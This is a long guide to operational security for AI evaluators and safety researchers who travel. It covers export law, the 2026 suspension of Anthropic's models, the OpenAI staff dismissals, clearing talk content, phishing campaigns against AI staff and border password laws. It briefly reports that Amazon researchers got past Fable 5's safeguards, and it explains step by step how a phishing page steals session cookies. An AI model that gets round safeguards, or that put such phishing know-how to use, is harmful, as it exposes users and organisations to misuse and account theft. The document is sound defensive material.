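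Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster built for joint safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, and connecting it to national systems may mean describing those systems to a rival. Some infrastructure is fairly harmless, including general software for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

Evaluations are also a riskier topic. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance in tests, such as scaffolding, make the model more useful too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results on many tasks and was later added to the standing instructions of some models. A good test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of hacking skills may draw on sensitive knowledge, and joint testing can require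 privileged access to a model. Tests for bias or false statements raise far fewer of these problems.

Bucknall and colleagues base these judgements on reasoning about each area, not on a record of cooperation that went wrong, and they leave others to compare the benefits. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, so he has a professional interest in such meetings continuing, though his co-authors come from a wide range of institutions. The categories are also too broad to settle what someone may say. A talk on verification that mentions an unfixed flaw in a chip could do more damage than one on testing for bias. The categories are more useful for choosing an agenda. For example, the evaluator could offer the Shanghai organisers a session on verification instead of one on her tests.

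### How export law treats a conversation

Export controls may apply even to a well-chosen topic. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as goods. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product or software, whether or not it is written down. An American evaluator who explains a controlled technique to a Chinese colleague over dinner in Singapore has exported it, and may need a licence for exports to China, even though neither of them is there.

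Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, such as at a dinner in San Francisco, is a "deemed export". The rules treat it as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. They exempt people with US permanent residence or asylum. A company can therefore need a licence for a meeting in its own office, and a researcher can break export law without travelling abroad.

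Most conversations about AI safety need no licence. The strictest controls apply to technology on a published list. Information that isn't on the list can go freely to most countries, but not to embargoed countries, certain military users or blacklisted organisations. The list used to include the weights of some advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that added them, and a new rule removed them on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

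Evaluators need to be more careful than most because of what models can produce in testing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, judged case by case. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon or break into a network may receive controlled information without noticing, because nobody labelled it. If she then shows the transcript to a foreign colleague, she could be exporting that information. Transcripts from dangerous-capability tests should therefore stay out of talks unless an export specialist has read them.

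Two exemptions cover ordinary academic work. The first is for published information, which means technology available to the public without restrictions, whether in a journal, on an open website, or at a conference that interested members of the public can attend. It also covers sending a manuscript to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers if the aim is to publish it. The second is for fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

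These exemptions stop sooner than many academics expect:

- A closed, invitation-only workshop isn't open to the public, so presenting something there doesn't make it published.
- An evaluator whose contract lets a company veto her findings has probably accepted a restriction, so her results may not count as fundamental research. A review that only checks for the company's own secrets before publication doesn't usually have this effect.
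- Controlled information that someone gives her so that she can do the research stays controlled, even if her results are free to publish.
- The published paper is exempt, but the unpublished detail she adds when someone asks a good question is not.

The exemptions also have no effect on contracts. A result can be legal to export and still belong to a company that hasn't agreed to its release.

More than one country's rules can apply to the same traveller. A British academic who holds American technology has to consider American export controls as well as the UK's. A Chinese researcher has to consider China's export and state secrets laws, which can cover information that her Western hosts would think ordinary.

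### Logging in from abroad, and the June directive

A remote login is harder to classify than a talk. If the evaluator opens a controlled file from her hotel in Shanghai, the information has travelled to China, and she may need a licence or an exception. If she only runs something on a distant computer, she may not receive anything controlled. For years BIS treated this kind of remote use as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the provider of computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology".

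On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

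The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

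On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with some trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a set of US organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

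The episode left the law unsettled. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown call it novel both to treat a model as a controlled item and to treat access to it as an export. They cite opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS did not treat access to remote software as an export, and a bill in Congress that would hardly be necessary if BIS already had the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Homeland Security Newswire notes that the government could issue a similar order for any company's next model.

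In November BIS restricted another kind of remote access, to advanced chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule targets the owners and suppliers of data centres, and a visiting researcher's login falls far below its threshold. But it suggests that the old guidance on remote computing is a weak basis for planning a trip.

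Access rules can change while a researcher is in the air. A Canadian researcher at a US company might fly to London to discuss a new model with the UK AI Security Institute and find on landing that she can no longer legally access the model, though her American colleague still can. Before she leaves, her employer should name one person who will tell her if the rules change. If her login stops working, she should call that person rather than borrow a colleague's account.

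### Contracts and the dismissals at OpenAI

Contracts restrict most safety researchers more tightly than export law does, and are easier to break by accident. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how unclear the limits can be, even for people whose work involves talking to outsiders.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, Korbak as the technical point of contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

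OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with that person. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

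OpenAI has said that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their public letter. It says it doesn't dismiss people for good-faith mistakes and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face case.

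The researchers say outside contact was part of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email.

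Korbak, Wang and Balesni give more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They write that Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by human monitors, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They add that internal policy for the Hugging Face investigation was still taking shape while Korbak was working on it. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported the email within minutes of opening it by mistake. The three also deny leaking to the press.

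Both accounts could be partly true. A company can ask an employee to work closely with an evaluator and still have a legitimate complaint about a particular document or channel. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what information left the company, how, and with what permission, and OpenAI hasn't published any of that. Employers often have legal reasons to keep quiet about dismissals, but the three say they never received a written explanation either, so they can't answer the central charge in detail.

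It is safest for a traveller to get written permission that specifies the topics, people and channels it covers. "You can talk to METR" leaves all three open. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more precise. In October it announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. Even that permission wouldn't obviously cover talking to a METR employee at a restaurant in Seoul with three people from other organisations at the table.

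Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution on a phone that a border officer might search or a thief might steal. But in a later dispute with an employer, they can look like concealment, and they destroy the record that might have cleared the sender. Before the trip, a researcher should agree with her employer on which app she will use for work and how long it will keep messages, and she should not change the setting afterwards.

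None of this should stop anyone from reporting wrongdoing. OpenAI (2026) published a policy in January that protects employees who raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules, but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A traveller with a serious worry about a model should use a protected route, with a lawyer's advice if necessary, rather than discuss it with a friendly stranger at a conference.

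### Sorting the contents of a talk

Suppose the evaluator accepts an invitation to speak at an open conference in Singapore about how to tell whether a model behaves better when it detects a test. Her best evidence comes from a model that a company won't release for another two months. This example is invented, but most evaluators would sort what they can and can't discuss in a similar way.

| What she might include | Decision | Why |
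|---|---|---|
| The method, as her published paper describes it | May be said | It is already public |
| Results on models that anyone can use, from published reports | May be said | The same |
| Common mistakes in designing such tests | May be said | General knowledge, with no company's information in it |
| An improvement to the method that she made while testing the unreleased model | Needs clearance | It may reveal how the model works, or help others get more out of theirs |
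| "One recent model failed a third of the tests" | Needs clearance | The audience may work out which model she means |
| A weakness in a company's monitoring that it has since fixed | Needs clearance | Other companies may have the same weakness |
| The unreleased model's name, scores or launch date | Must not be said | Confidential, and valuable to competitors and investors |
| Whether her organisation has access to it | Must not be said | Either answer helps someone map who is testing what |
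| Prompts that got dangerous help from a model | Must not be said | Others could reuse them, and the answers may be controlled technology |
| Weaknesses that nobody has fixed | Must not be said | An attacker could use them |

The middle group takes the most thought. Leaving out a model's name protects very little if the audience can work out which model it is. If her organisation is known to work with five companies, and four of them released new models last month, "an upcoming model" points to the fifth company's. She could instead combine results from several models, or wait until after the launch. Even if a newspaper has already printed a leaked score for the model, she can't confirm it, because confirmation from someone who ran the test is stronger evidence than the article.

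A researcher should first clear her talk with her own employer. If her slides include material from two companies, sending the full deck to both for approval leaks each one's information to the other, so her employer should send each company only its own part. Someone who understands export law should then read anything about chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking abilities. These reviews take weeks, and reviewers may cut things she considers important. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from a pilot in which METR researchers worked inside the company. If the cuts change the talk's overall message, she should ask permission to say that a company reviewed it and removed material, because listeners will otherwise assume the talk is complete.

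A researcher giving a talk abroad should get her likely answers approved as well as her slides, since most problems in a talk arise during questions. Posting the approved slides publicly before she flies also helps, because their contents then count as published under American export rules and she can point to them when a question goes further. The approval covers only that talk to that audience, so if a local lab invites her to give a more informal version the next morning, she should stick to the posted slides or ask for approval again.

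Her answers have to be true. If someone asks whether she has tested a particular company's next model, she can reply, "I never discuss which unreleased models we have or haven't tested." She should say this even when the answer is no, because a denial can also reveal information. If asked to compare the next generation with the current one, she can say, "I only compare models that people can already use, but I'm happy to do that."

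Some people will press harder. One may claim to know the answer already and offer a slightly wrong number, hoping the researcher will correct it. She can say, "I can't help with that one," and should say it just as calmly if the number is right. If someone suggests speaking off the record, she can say, "My answer's the same either way." A flat refusal may seem rude to a senior official or her host, so she can offer a next step: "My employer approves what I present. If you email me the question, I'll pass it on." An email gives her a written record of the question, and many people who were only probing for information will never send one.

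## Preparing devices, accounts and files

The evaluator going to Singapore has cleared her slides and her likely answers, but an attacker can take information from her phone, laptop and dozen accounts without speaking to her. Some kinds of attack are far better documented than others, and some of the most famous have the least evidence behind them. A traveller with limited time and money should consider how well documented each attack is when deciding what to prepare for.

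### Invitations and papers that carry an attack

Spear-phishing is the best-documented attack on people who work on AI, and it often starts before the trip. Speakers expect strangers to send them forms and papers, so attackers send the same things. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found a conference registration form, a paper abstract and several conference invitations among the decoy documents in one family of attacks.

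In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint spotted emails to fewer than 10 people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The sender used a free email account, posed as someone having trouble with an AI tool, and asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, an attached zip file installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Proofpoint thought the aim was probably to get non-public information about generative AI. It found signs of Chinese-speaking operators but could not link the campaign to a state objective with high confidence.

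That October, OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent such emails to some of its staff in May. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes an attachment called "some problems.zip", the same name Proofpoint had published, so the two reports almost certainly describe one campaign. Anyone who opened the file would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of corporate inboxes, but the group had also written to employees' personal addresses, which a company's filters don't normally cover.

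By 2026 attackers no longer needed to send an attachment. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes a China-aligned group, which the company tracks as TA419, that posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February and asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on military uses of Claude. From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker, inviting AI policy experts to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report.

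Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The first email contained no link for a filter to catch. If the target replied, the group sent a link to what looked like a shared folder on Microsoft's OneDrive, with a fake login window drawn inside the page. The page passed whatever the target typed to the real Microsoft site and submitted the one-time code as soon as it became valid. The attackers could then copy the session cookie, a small file that shows a website that someone has already logged in, and use it to open the account without the password or another code.

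The campaign seems to have targeted fewer than 10 people. Reuters identified one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He noticed small inconsistencies in the invitation and asked other people in the field about it, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*.

Other campaigns have succeeded. Cisco Talos investigated spear-phishing of Taiwanese academics, think tanks and civil society groups in March 2026 and traced it to a wider operation that had affected or targeted 16 organisations in eight Asian countries. Talos counted about 350 compromised computers (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*). Some decoys were invitations that imitated real events.

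AI makes such messages easier to write and harder to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an Iranian state-backed group that gave Google's model Gemini a target's biography and asked it for a persona likely to get a response. The report also warns that attackers can use AI to exchange several friendly messages with a target before sending anything harmful, and that clumsy grammar is no longer a reliable warning sign.

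*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites a 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for traditional phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants judged AI-written spear-phishing messages and chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses, though they may behave differently with their own email. The most personalised messages were rated only 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 100-point scale, so deleting an online biography would probably give a researcher little protection.

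Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by state hacking groups in 2025. In September 2026, it described a Chinese state group seeking AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America, and extortion gangs that had stolen models, prompts and source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

### Spyware, hotel networks and chargers

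Commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments, takes over a phone and reads messages after the app has decrypted them, so encrypted messengers such as Signal don't protect against it. Some versions get in through a flaw in how the phone handles an incoming message, without the owner touching anything. In April 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that more than half of the world's states had bought hacking tools. It added that buyers, who first used spyware on journalists and opposition figures, were increasingly using it on finance and business leaders, according to iPress.ua's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*.

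The publicly reported attacks on AI staff used much cheaper tools. SugarGh0st is a variant of an old, widely available program, and TA419 adapted a free phishing kit. Most travelling researchers are therefore more likely to encounter a fake login page than spyware, though someone who knows a government's negotiating position might face either.

Updates fix the flaws that phone makers know about. To help protect against unknown flaws, iPhones have an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which blocks most message attachments and some web features because attackers have used them to get in. In *Triple Threat* (2023), Citizen Lab reported that Lockdown Mode had initially given people real-time warnings of one attack with the Pegasus spyware, and it found no case in which that attack succeeded on a phone with the setting on. Android's equivalent is Advanced Protection.

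Hostile networks are a more limited threat than they used to be because most websites and apps now encrypt their traffic. Whoever controls the hotel Wi-Fi can generally see which services a guest uses but can't read her messages. They can still show her a false login page or offer her a fake software update. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group it called Darkhotel, which waited for particular business travellers to join hotel networks in Asia and then offered them infected updates.

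States can do the same on a larger scale. In *Frozen in transit* (2025), Microsoft described a Russian state group that intercepted the connections of foreign embassies in Moscow at the internet provider level. The group redirected diplomats' devices to a page like a hotel Wi-Fi login and prompted their users to install malware disguised as security software. Switching from hotel Wi-Fi to a local mobile network wouldn't have helped much against an attacker in that position.

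A researcher can protect herself by installing all updates before she leaves and refusing any that a network offers her. A VPN, which sends all her traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, hides from the hotel which services she uses. Some countries restrict VPNs, so she should check the local law first. A VPN does not protect her from phishing links, because it encrypts her traffic without checking whether the page she visits is genuine.

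Public charging points get far more attention than the evidence justifies. A USB cable carries data as well as power, so a tampered charger could in principle copy files or install software. The FBI and the US Federal Communications Commission have both warned travellers about this, but the commission has said it knows of no confirmed cases. Phones normally require the user's approval before sharing data over a cable. *ChoiceJacking* (2025), a paper from Graz University of Technology, showed that a malicious charger could give that approval itself on phones from several major makers, and Apple and Google have since released fixes. Travellers can avoid the problem at little cost by using their own plug and cable in an ordinary wall socket, so there is no reason to spend training time on it.

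### When someone else has the device

Theft is probably the most common of these events, and most thieves want to sell the hardware. If a thief does want the data, how much they could read depends on whether the device was on.

A modern phone encrypts its storage with keys that depend on the owner's passcode and on a secret inside one of the phone's chips. When the phone starts, most files stay unreadable until the owner enters the passcode. The phone then keeps many of the keys in memory, even while the screen is locked, so that it can receive messages and show who is calling. Police forces and intelligence services buy extraction tools that exploit flaws in locked phones. Such a tool may be able to read most of the contents of a phone that has been unlocked since it started, but it usually has to guess the passcode first if the phone hasn't been.

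The length of a passcode and the types of characters in it strongly affect how long it takes to guess. Apple designs iPhones so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds, even for an attacker who has got around the limit on wrong attempts. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit codes would take about 22 hours, while trying all of the roughly 2.2 billion six-character codes made from lower-case letters and digits would take about five and a half years.

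A traveller should therefore use a longer passcode and switch her phone off before she sleeps, goes through an airport or leaves it anywhere. iPhones and many Android phones now restart by themselves after about three days without an unlock, but that is too late to protect a phone left in a room during dinner. Switching the phone off doesn't help if someone has watched her type the passcode, so a privacy screen is worth having. OpenAI tells staff to use them on public transport, according to Mint. Border rules determine when officials can legally demand the passcode.

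Full-disk encryption prevents a thief from reading the files on a stolen laptop if the laptop is off. If it is only asleep, the key is still in memory, and an attacker may be able to extract it. Many Windows laptops also release the key automatically when they start, so their owners should set a start-up PIN. Encryption doesn't protect against malware, which can read whatever the owner can once she logs in. It also doesn't protect copies in a cloud account or files she has emailed.

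Disk encryption protects the contents of a laptop better than the laptop itself. An intruder in a hotel room could leave the disk alone and alter the software that runs before it unlocks, or hide a device that records typing. When the owner returns and types her password, she reveals it to the intruder. Security people call this an "evil maid" attack. It takes physical access, preparation for that model of laptop and often a second visit, so a criminal would rarely bother, but an intelligence service that can get a room key could do it.

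Public cases of tampering with unattended laptops that give names and dates are very rare, as they are for other losses abroad. Secure start-up, which checks that nobody has changed the laptop's start-up software, stops some forms of tampering. A hotel safe gives very little protection because staff can open it. The surest defence is to carry the laptop everywhere or leave it at home. If the laptop has been out of a researcher's control, she should stop using it and have someone check it when she returns.

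### Eight steps before departure

The order of preparation matters because the early steps reduce what the later ones have to protect.

| Step | What it defeats | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove data | Theft or copying of old files, messages and saved keys | What she remembers, and what she writes or receives on the trip |
| 2. Take a loaner or a cleaned device | Copying of forgotten files, and malware that would follow her home on her main laptop | Anything the device can reach through her accounts |
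| 3. Update it | Attacks through flaws that makers have fixed | Flaws that nobody has fixed, and fake login pages |
| 4. Reduce account privileges | Use of a stolen login to reach models or other people's files | The email and calendar she still needs |
| 5. Carry hardware security keys | Fake login pages and stolen passwords | Malware on the device, and stolen session cookies |
| 6. Set up recovery | Being locked out after a loss, and improvised workarounds | Someone who impersonates her to the help desk |
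| 7. Turn on the phone's high-security mode | Many spyware attacks | Fake login pages, and anyone who has the passcode |
| 8. Agree a way to verify colleagues | Impersonation, including with a cloned voice | A real colleague who is acting under pressure |

Deleting documents does not remove all the sensitive data from a laptop. Evaluators' laptops often hold API keys, which are strings of text that let a program use an AI model or a cloud service without a person logging in. Anyone who copies a key can generally use it until it is cancelled. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a server on which attackers were managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI and cloud services. A researcher should cancel the keys on her laptop before she leaves and create new ones when she gets home. She should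 also review chat histories, downloaded email and the logs that AI coding assistants keep.

Because it is hard to find everything sensitive on a device, it is safer to start with an empty one and add what the trip needs. A loaner is the simplest option. A researcher without one can back up her own laptop, wipe it, reinstall the system and restore her files after the trip. Either way, the usual mistake is to sign in to her normal cloud account on the clean device, which then downloads years of email and photos. She needs a separate account for the trip, with her slides, bookings and the few contacts she will use.

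Installing updates promptly has become more urgent. On 16 November 2026 Google reported the first system it had seen attackers use to find and exploit software flaws without a person directing each step. The system compared popular web software before and after each security fix to identify the flaw, then wrote an attack for anyone who hadn't installed the fix. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that it appears to have been aimed at French media, entertainment and education websites, so the case is only limited evidence of a risk to phones. But the method could work on other software, and a traveller who puts off updates for two weeks because of slow hotel Wi-Fi gives an attacker time to use it.

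If TA419 had got into the evaluator's account, it could have read whatever that account could open. Before she travels, her employer should therefore remove her administrator rights and her access to the unreleased model, and set a date for restoring them. It should not restore them early because of an email alone, since a thief with access to her mailbox would send the same request.

A hardware security key is a small device that a researcher plugs into a laptop or taps on a phone to log in. It works only with the web address where she registered it, so a fake Microsoft page can't collect anything an attacker could use to log in. Passkeys work the same way, using a secret stored on a phone or computer, and are free. Proofpoint recommended passkeys after the TA419 campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*. Neither method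 protects an account that still accepts a code by text message as a fallback, because the fake page can show an error for the key and ask for the code instead, so she should turn the fallback off. A key also can't protect a session that is already open, so she should log out of accounts she has finished with.

Removing the fallback makes recovery more important. She should register two keys, take one and leave the other with someone she trusts. She should leave her recovery codes at home with someone who can read one to her over the phone. She also needs a paper copy of the number to call if she loses everything. People who stored the number only on a stolen phone often end up borrowing a stranger's laptop.

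Researchers should turn on their phone's high-security mode about a week before the trip to find out which websites and attachments stop working.

A researcher and her colleagues can agree to verify any unusual request by hanging up and calling back on a number they already have. A shared phrase helps if they can't reach that number. Requests that sound routine, such as a change of meeting place with a new link, are the most important to check. Proofpoint also advises people TA419 targets to check unexpected messages through another channel.

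### A company's budget and a researcher's own

A company with a security team can do all eight steps for its staff. Suppose its staff take 300 trips a year and each trip ties up a laptop for two weeks, including the time to wipe it. About 12 laptops would be in use at once on average, so a pool of 30 would cover busy conference weeks. At $1,200 each, they would cost $36,000, less than a security engineer's annual salary. These figures are invented, but with other plausible figures the main expense would probably still be the people who prepare the devices, watch for odd logins and answer calls at night.

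A nonprofit researcher who pays for herself has none of that. *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources*, published in 2024 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from several allied countries, is a guide for civil society groups that states may target. It advises them to keep software up to date, use phishing-resistant logins, close unused accounts, give each account only the access it needs, and plan for an incident. It also advises individuals to limit what they publish about themselves and verify new contacts. Most of these steps take time but no money.

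The guide covers everyday security, so she has to add the steps that are specific to travel. With rough prices, her budget might be:

- Updates, passkeys, a longer passcode, the high-security mode and a verification phrase cost nothing.
- Two hardware keys cost about $60 to $100, and a privacy screen about $30.
- A basic laptop for travel costs about $250 and will last for several trips. Without one, she can wipe her own for the price of an afternoon.

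For under $400, she can therefore match most of what a company does against fake login pages, theft and copied files. If she has only $100, she should buy the keys, because phishing is the attack that has worked best against people like her. The pattern is similar at large organisations, where 88% of incidents began through one of four routes that include phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

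She can't pay someone to notice that an attack has worked, but she can turn on login alerts and ask a friend at another organisation to be her contact while she travels. Access Now, a digital-rights group, runs a free 24-hour helpline for civil society. A small AI policy nonprofit may qualify, so she should ask before the trip. If she holds a company's confidential material, she can reasonably ask that company to lend her a device, since it would bear much of the loss if the material were stolen.

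### Rules that people will follow

Some security staff worry that strict rules backfire. If the loaner can't open the conference app, translate a menu or call home, the traveller will take her own phone as well. Soon she'll use it to message colleagues about work, and her employer will know nothing about its state. The NCSC has given a similar warning about staff turning to AI tools their employer hasn't approved, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The emails sent to OpenAI staff's personal addresses in 2024 show that attackers already look for less protected accounts.

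The objection is right about some rules, and the earlier example of the evaluator's trip can show when. In that example, a successful attack did 400 points of harm with her everyday devices and 150 with a sensible loaner. Suppose a much stricter loaner would cut the harm to 100, but 30% of travellers would give up on it and work on their everyday devices instead. The average harm would be 190 points (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 400). If only 5% gave up on the sensible loaner, its average would be 162.5. The stricter loaner would then do better only if fewer than about 21% of travellers gave up on it. An employer that never asks its travellers won't know how many do.

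The objection doesn't apply to rules that work without the traveller's cooperation. For example, if the server that holds the unreleased model rejects logins from her account that week, she can't log in to it from any phone. Employers can be strictest about this kind of access and more relaxed about maps and messages to family. They can also let her bring her own phone if she updates it and removes her work accounts first.

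Whoever writes the rules for loan devices should use one for a working day before anyone travels with it. They should book a taxi, open the organisers' app, join a video call and message home, because travellers will use their own phones for anything they can't do on the loan device.

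## Border searches, compelled passwords and bans on leaving

An evaluator with a clean laptop and a long passcode may still face compelled access, a legal demand that she unlock a device or give up a password. The consequences of refusing depend on where she is and often on her passport. A US border officer can keep an American's phone but must let her into the country, while he can turn away a visiting Canadian. In Hong Kong, police can seek to have either of them prosecuted for refusing.

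| | Hong Kong | Mainland China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may search | Police | Immigration and state security officers | Border officers | Police and some border officers |
| Suspicion needed | Reasonable grounds to suspect evidence of a national security offence, and normally a warrant | None stated for checks on identity and purpose of travel | None for a basic search | None, if officers are checking for terrorism or hostile activity for a foreign state |
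| Passwords | Police can require them | Travellers must provide "electronic data" on request | Officers can ask for them | Officers can require them |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to one year in prison and HK$100,000 | None stated for immigration checks; up to 10 days' detention for obstructing state security officers | No crime, but officers can keep the device | Up to three months in prison and £2,500 at the border |
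| Citizens and visitors | Same duty | Officials can bar visitors from entering and citizens from leaving | Officers must admit citizens but can turn visitors away | Same duty |

### Hong Kong's rules of March 2026

On 23 March 2026 Hong Kong amended the rules its police use to enforce the National Security Law, which Beijing imposed on the city in 2020. The changes took effect immediately, according to the Hong Kong government's *Nat’l security practical rules updated* (2026). Police could already search a device with a magistrate's warrant, and they can now also require people to hand over the password or help decrypt it.

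Refusing to give a password carries up to one year in prison and a fine of up to HK$100,000 (about US$12,800), according to *Traveling Abroad?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. Lying about a password, or giving other false or misleading information, carries up to three years and HK$500,000. The rules cover residents, visitors and passengers changing planes at the airport, as well as anyone an officer believes knows the password, which could include an assistant or a spouse. Two evaluators who travel together and share a laptop password could both be ordered to give it.

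Lehigh University's *Security Considerations for Travel to or Through Hong Kong* warns that even professional privilege, such as the confidentiality between lawyer and client, does not apply during these inspections. An evaluator's contract with an AI company gives her a weaker claim to confidentiality, so it would not excuse her from unlocking her phone. Mayer Brown also points out that the rules don't explicitly limit police to data stored on the device. If her phone is logged in to her work email, unlocking it could give them access to the mailbox too.

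On 26 March 2026, the U.S. Consulate General in Hong Kong warned Americans in a *Security Alert* that refusing to give Hong Kong police their passwords was now a crime, even for passengers in transit. The alert didn't mention warrants. China's foreign ministry summoned the consul general to protest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Visitors Also Face Penalties for Refusing to Provide Phone Passwords*.

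A day after the alert, the Hong Kong government replied in *HKSAR Government strongly disapproves of misleading information and biased smear*. The government said that police must have reasonable grounds to suspect that a device contains evidence of a national security offence, and that "under normal circumstances" they must get a magistrate's warrant before they can require a password. It denied that officers could demand phones from people on the street at random. In a June letter to The Japan Times, it described the exception to the warrant rule as "circumstances of emergency".

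The government describes the rules more precisely, and the consulate is right about what happens to someone who refuses a valid demand. A passenger in an interview room, though, can't easily tell whether a demand is valid. She can ask to see the warrant and to speak to a lawyer, but if officers claim an emergency and she refuses a demand that turns out to be valid, she could go to prison.

There are no figures on how often police use the power. Most researchers changing planes in Hong Kong will probably never encounter it. The risk is greater for someone whose work officials could connect to national security, which has covered more since 2024, when the city added offences such as espionage and "external interference". For example, a researcher who has been asking staff at a Hong Kong lab about unpublished work has more reason for concern than one who is only changing planes.

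### Similar powers in Britain and mainland China

The Hong Kong government pointed out that Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and the United States also have laws that let investigators require help with decryption. The comparison holds for prison terms. According to The Asia Business Daily, refusing is punishable by up to five years in prison in the UK and up to ten in Singapore, where the evaluator is due to give her talk. The British maximum applies to defying a formal decryption notice in a national security case.

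British officers have a separate power at ports and airports that requires no suspicion. Under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000, they can hold a traveller for up to six hours, search her devices and demand her passwords to find out whether she is involved in terrorism. A 2019 law added a very similar power to check for hostile activity on behalf of a foreign state, and officers could use it on someone carrying AI secrets.

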